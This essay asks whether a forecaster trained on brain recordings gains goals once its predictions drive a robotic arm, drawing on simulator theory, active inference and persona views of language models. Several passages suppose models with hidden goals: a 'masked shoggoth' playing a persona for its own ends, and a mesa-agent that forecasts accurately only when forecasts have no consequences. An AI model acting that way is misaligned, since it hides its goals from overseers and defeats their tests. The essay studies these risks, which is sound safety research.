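A forecaster that only makes predictions can't take anybody's bread. That changes if its predictions control a robotic arm, in a loop like this one:

1. The forecaster receives the last ten seconds of brain activity and a live picture of a table with a loaf on it.
2. A program draws a sample from the forecast for the next 20 milliseconds and adds it to the history.
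3. A decoder turns the sampled activity of the motor cortex into a small movement of the arm.
4. A camera takes a new picture of the table, and the cycle begins again.

With a speech decoder and a microphone, the same loop could hold a conversation. The loop doesn't retrain the forecaster, so if the forecaster wanted nothing before, that hasn't changed. But if it simulates the hungry volunteer well, the arm will probably still take the loaf.

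Suppose she starts to reach about once every ten seconds, or in one 20-millisecond bin out of 500. An accurate forecaster then gives a reach a probability of 0.002 in each bin. The program draws 1,500 samples in half a minute, and the probability that at least one of them starts a reach is

1 − 0.998^1500 = 0.95

The estimate for each bin is as small as ever, but sampling it so often makes a reach nearly certain.

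Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds discuss the same change for language models in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*. When role-play can affect the world, through a user or through tools such as email, they think the difference between playing an agent that acts for itself and being one "starts to look a little moot". They still maintain that the underlying simulator has no goals. A footnote defines "agent" in the usual engineering sense, as software that observes its surroundings and acts on them in a closed loop. The forecaster with its camera and arm fits that definition even if it wants nothing.

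Knowing whose want it is still helps to predict what the arm will do next. If the want belongs to the simulated volunteer, it should fade after she eats. But in this loop, the camera shows the loaf leaving the table while no food reaches a stomach and no hormones signal to her brain that she is full. An accurate simulation of a hungry woman might therefore keep taking bread for as long as somebody supplied it. Neither the real volunteer nor the forecaster wants unlimited bread; the behaviour occurs because the loop returns the sight of food without its effects.

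On Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander considers the view that a pure simulator is not worrying in itself but becomes so when it successfully simulates an agent, because that agent can have dangerous goals. His example is a superintelligence trained to simulate Darth Vader. On this view, a language model becomes worrying when further training makes it reliably simulate one agent. A predictor trained on the activity of one person's whole brain would simulate one agent from the start.

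### How close neuroscience is to a model that behaves

Neuroscientists are a long way from building such a loop for a person. Park, de Polavieja and colleagues (2026) note in *Integrative neurocybernetic modeling in the era of large-scale neuroscience* that researchers have developed most large neural models for decoding or diagnosis, not for generating natural behaviour. They want a model that can "behave", meaning produce meaningful behaviour in real time when connected to a body and realistic surroundings. "Neurocybernetic" refers to cybernetics, the study of control and feedback that Norbert Wiener and Ross Ashby developed in the mid-twentieth century.

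In open-loop training, a model learns from recordings alone. Once it acts, its own actions lead it into situations that the recordings rarely contain. For example, the arm might knock the loaf onto the floor, which the volunteer never did in the laboratory. The model then has to predict her response to something it has never encountered.

In closed-loop training, the model acts in an environment and learns from the results. This requires an objective, but nobody can write down everything an animal is trying to achieve, from staying fed to getting along with other animals. Park and colleagues say that models trained only this way usually don't behave like animals, even with an accurate simulated body. They propose training on recordings first, gradually adding periods of action under safety constraints, and finally training on both together.

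They don't discuss what their plan implies for simulator theory. The first stage is a large network that learns to fill in hidden parts of neural and behavioural recordings, so it satisfies premises 1 and 2. That network then serves as a teacher for a second model with a more understandable structure, which learns to meet "control objectives" while acting. The second model satisfies neither premise, because its outputs change what it encounters next and its training rewards results.

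Park and colleagues treat the brain as a controller with hidden objectives and want their model to work the same way. The finished model would therefore have goals by design, even if its teacher had none. They also warn that several explanations may fit the same data. For example, a model of a thirsty mouse could learn the objective of licking after a touch, when the mouse's objective was to get water.

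### Predictions that change the next recording

Even a model that never receives a reward may stop being a passive observer if its outputs affect its later data. *Why Simulator AIs want to be Active Inference AIs*, an essay based mostly on Jan Kulveit's ideas, argues this using active inference, a theory of the brain. In this theory, a brain can reduce its prediction errors by changing its expectations or by changing the world to match them. Some expectations, called fixed priors, resist change and work rather like wants. If a brain always expects to be well fed, hunger contradicts that expectation, and eating makes it true again.

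On Kulveit's account, a simulator is a system of this kind that does not act. But language models do affect the text they learn from, because people publish what the models write, carry out their plans and pick up their phrases. In *Bridging Predictive Minds*, Kulveit concludes that language models fit the theory except that they lack a tight feedback loop between acting and perceiving the effects.

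 Otherwise, he concludes, language models fit the theory.

The essay lists several ways the loop can close, including continuous learning, fine-tuning and live internet access, some of which are now common. The arm and camera close it for the forecaster immediately, because each new picture shows what its last sample did. Those pictures can't change what the network has learned while its weights are frozen, but retraining adds a second, slower loop.

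Suppose a kitchen robot puts out bread more often when the forecaster predicts that the volunteer is likely to eat it. The forecast starts at 80 per cent, but she eats bread on 60 per cent of mornings. Each week, retraining moves the forecast halfway towards her current habit, while the extra bread moves her habit a tenth of the way towards the forecast. After one week, the forecast is 70 per cent and she eats bread on 62 per cent of mornings. Both eventually settle at 63 per cent.

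The forecast is now accurate, partly because she has changed. If it had started at 0.4, both would have settled at 0.57, so the direction of the change depends on the initial error, not on any preference for bread. Kulveit likewise says none of this requires the model to want anything.

He also suggests, more speculatively, that training could favour calculations that succeed by changing the world. For example, a language model might find a good way to explain a formula. If people learn the explanation and repeat it in papers, the next model gets a lower loss if it contains the same calculation. But each round of training compares predictions with a fixed set of data, so it doesn't reward a prediction for having changed that data. The process favours calculations that happen to spread, without anything in the network planning for them to.

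Kulveit concludes that pure simulators are somewhat unstable, because they tend to become active inference systems once their outputs influence their inputs. A constant prediction may be enough for this to happen. The forecaster trained only on recordings from before breakfast always gives reaching a probability of 0.9. This is harmless when it only forecasts, but when its predictions control the arm, they keep the arm reaching, much as a fixed prior would. This still isn't wanting if the arm makes the same movement after someone has taken the bread away.

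### What rewards might add

A company that built a brain-trained robot would probably also reward it for useful work, such as moving loaves from an oven to a shelf. Premises 1 and 2 would then no longer hold, but the network might or might not acquire a goal of its own. Marks and colleagues describe a range of views on this question for language models. The last column of the table extends each view to a network trained on brain recordings from many volunteers.

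| View | Language model after further training | Brain-trained network after rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Operating system | The network is a neutral engine, and all goal-seeking belongs to the Assistant | The network only simulates people, though they may now be keener to move loaves |
| Router | A simple mechanism chooses the persona, and its choices can serve a goal that no persona has | A simple mechanism chooses which volunteer to simulate, and in what state |
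| Actor | Another humanlike character plays the Assistant and may distort the part | A simulated volunteer pretends to care about the loaves |
| Masked shoggoth (an alien, tentacled creature) | The network has inhuman goals and plays the Assistant to pursue them | The network has goals that no volunteer had, and simulates people only when that helps |

A router could be very simple. Suppose simulated volunteers reach for a loaf 90 per cent of the time when hungry and 10 per cent of the time when full, and the network simulates each state half the time. The arm then reaches in 50 per cent of trials. If rewards teach the network always to start from a hungry state, that rises to 90 per cent. The system as a whole now pursues the goal of filling a shelf, even though each simulated person behaves as before and none of them cares about that goal.

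Marks and colleagues give the example of an assistant trained to keep users engaged, which could search for a persona that each user finds engaging. They expect a router's goal to be easy to guess from its training, but think the goal may not carry over to very different situations.

Rewards can produce goal-directed behaviour without any personas. Programs that started from random weights have reached superhuman strength at chess and Go without learning from human games. Marks and colleagues give two reasons why language models might still rely mostly on personas. The first is that further training may teach them little that is fundamentally new. The evidence for this is mixed. One team found that language models struggle to learn encryption schemes that were rare in their original training, while another found that small models seemed to learn to solve hard chess puzzles from scratch.

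Their other reason is that the original training already supplies many characters who pursue goals, and adapting one of them is easier than building a new agent. Whether this applies to a brain-trained network depends on how much of a person it can simulate. A network that predicts a few hundred neurons in the visual cortex has no goal-seeking character to adapt. Training with rewards would have to build the pursuit of loaves out of something else, and the result would be closer to the shoggoth. A network that simulated a whole brain for hours could reuse the volunteer's planning.

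Marks and colleagues add that personas might matter less if developers train models on data that people can't sense, such as genomic data. Brain recordings are hard to classify this way because they come from people, but people can't perceive their own spike counts.

Researchers can look for changes by testing a model outside the setting in which it earned rewards. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats without the usual conversation format, it continued the text as though the request were part of a computer file, as a pure predictor might. But when they gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the beginning of a document about making anthrax, also outside a conversation, it always changed the subject.

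Researchers could disconnect the arm and have the reward-trained network forecast old recordings. If the volunteer reached in 60 per cent of those trials and the network now gives reaching an average probability of 80 per cent, the rewards have changed its predictions of her. Accurate forecasts would be reassuring but not conclusive, because a mesa-agent could forecast accurately whenever its forecasts had no consequences.

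### What the hopes for safer AI depend on

Some researchers hope that AI based on human brains would be easier to trust. The Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* report (2023) describes emulation as a possible source of software that is "human-aligned simply by being based directly on human brains". Using emulation this way also requires that powerful AI doesn't arrive too soon, that researchers can greatly speed up work on emulation, and that the faster work doesn't create other serious risks.

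For a true emulation, this hope depends mainly on the person having good goals, since the software copies her brain's own mechanism and has no separate predictor. For a forecaster, the simulated person must have good goals and the network must have none that could override them.

An emulation is not guaranteed to have good goals either, because people differ and circumstances change them. *Alignment as uploading with more steps* concludes that emulations of some people, but not all, would more or less keep acting on behalf of the person they came from. Torture could probably turn almost any emulation against its original. Without countermeasures, the two would also become less alike over time, so the emulation would have to keep studying the original to know what she wanted.

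*Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* discusses a plan by the researcher David Dalrymple, known as davidad, to scan and emulate a human brain. By one estimate in the discussion, the plan would need about 600,000 microscopes at $200,000 each, or $120 billion. A participant suggests that training a giant transformer to predict neural activity instead of text might be a shortcut, and wonders whether this would preserve the safety advantages of an emulation.

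Lisa Thiergart, another participant, doubts it. She worries that training might produce a system that has similar inputs and outputs but works differently inside. Such a system could behave unpredictably in new situations without any intention to deceive. Another speaker considers neural activity a slightly better target than words, because it reveals more about the process that generates behaviour, but shares her concern. A third suspects many people will worry about "humanish" systems, which behave like people but work differently inside. This speaker thinks copying the brain's structure makes this less likely, and expects experiments to settle the question by testing whether a simulation's responses have the same causes as a real brain's. These concerns are about the simulated person, so they would apply even if the predictor had no goals.

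Another proposal, which its supporters call superimitation, is to use the forecaster only to work out what the volunteer wants, and to have a second system pursue those goals more effectively than she could. They suggest that even a network that predicts magnetic brain scans might be good enough, because it wouldn't need to reproduce her whole mind. The proposal requires that her goals are good and that the forecaster has none that the second system could mistake for hers. But the second system has goals by design, so the forecaster's lack of them doesn't make the combination safe.

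Critics reply that human preferences are too poorly defined for this. For example, the volunteer wants bread at breakfast, but a powerful system that took her goal to be "more bread" could fill her house with it.

Opponents of brain-emulation research make an argument that depends on neither condition. They accept that a complete and faithful emulation could be very helpful and largely trustworthy, but they object that researchers would first produce partial emulations, which AI developers could use to build more capable systems that aren't human in the ways that matter. They think using machine learning to fill gaps in the biological data makes this worse, because finding an algorithm that works is much easier than finding the one a human brain uses. A forecaster trained only on recordings is an extreme case, since machine learning supplies nearly all of its mechanism.

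It is uncertain how much harm this would do. Language models became powerful with almost no help from brain recordings, so partial emulations might add little. The Foresight Institute report mentions the same worry and says there was no consensus about it.

Whether we can trust a simulated person also depends on whether the recordings capture the motives that make her trustworthy. These may be harder to learn than hunger. Suppose the volunteer reaches for bread with a probability of 0.9 when hungry and 0.1 when full, and she is hungry in half of the trials. Tracking her hunger lowers the average loss by 0.37 nats per trial. Suppose also that in one trial in a thousand she is hungry but a hungry child wants the last slice, and her probability of reaching falls to 0.05. Learning about her restraint lowers the average loss by only 0.002 nats per trial, about 1/185 of the reduction from tracking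 hunger.

A forecaster could therefore learn her appetite well and miss her kindness almost entirely, with little effect on its accuracy. If it controlled an arm that reached for food a thousand times a day, the child would be there for about one of those reaches. The forecaster would usually take the bread that the real volunteer would have left for the child, even though it wouldn't want the bread.
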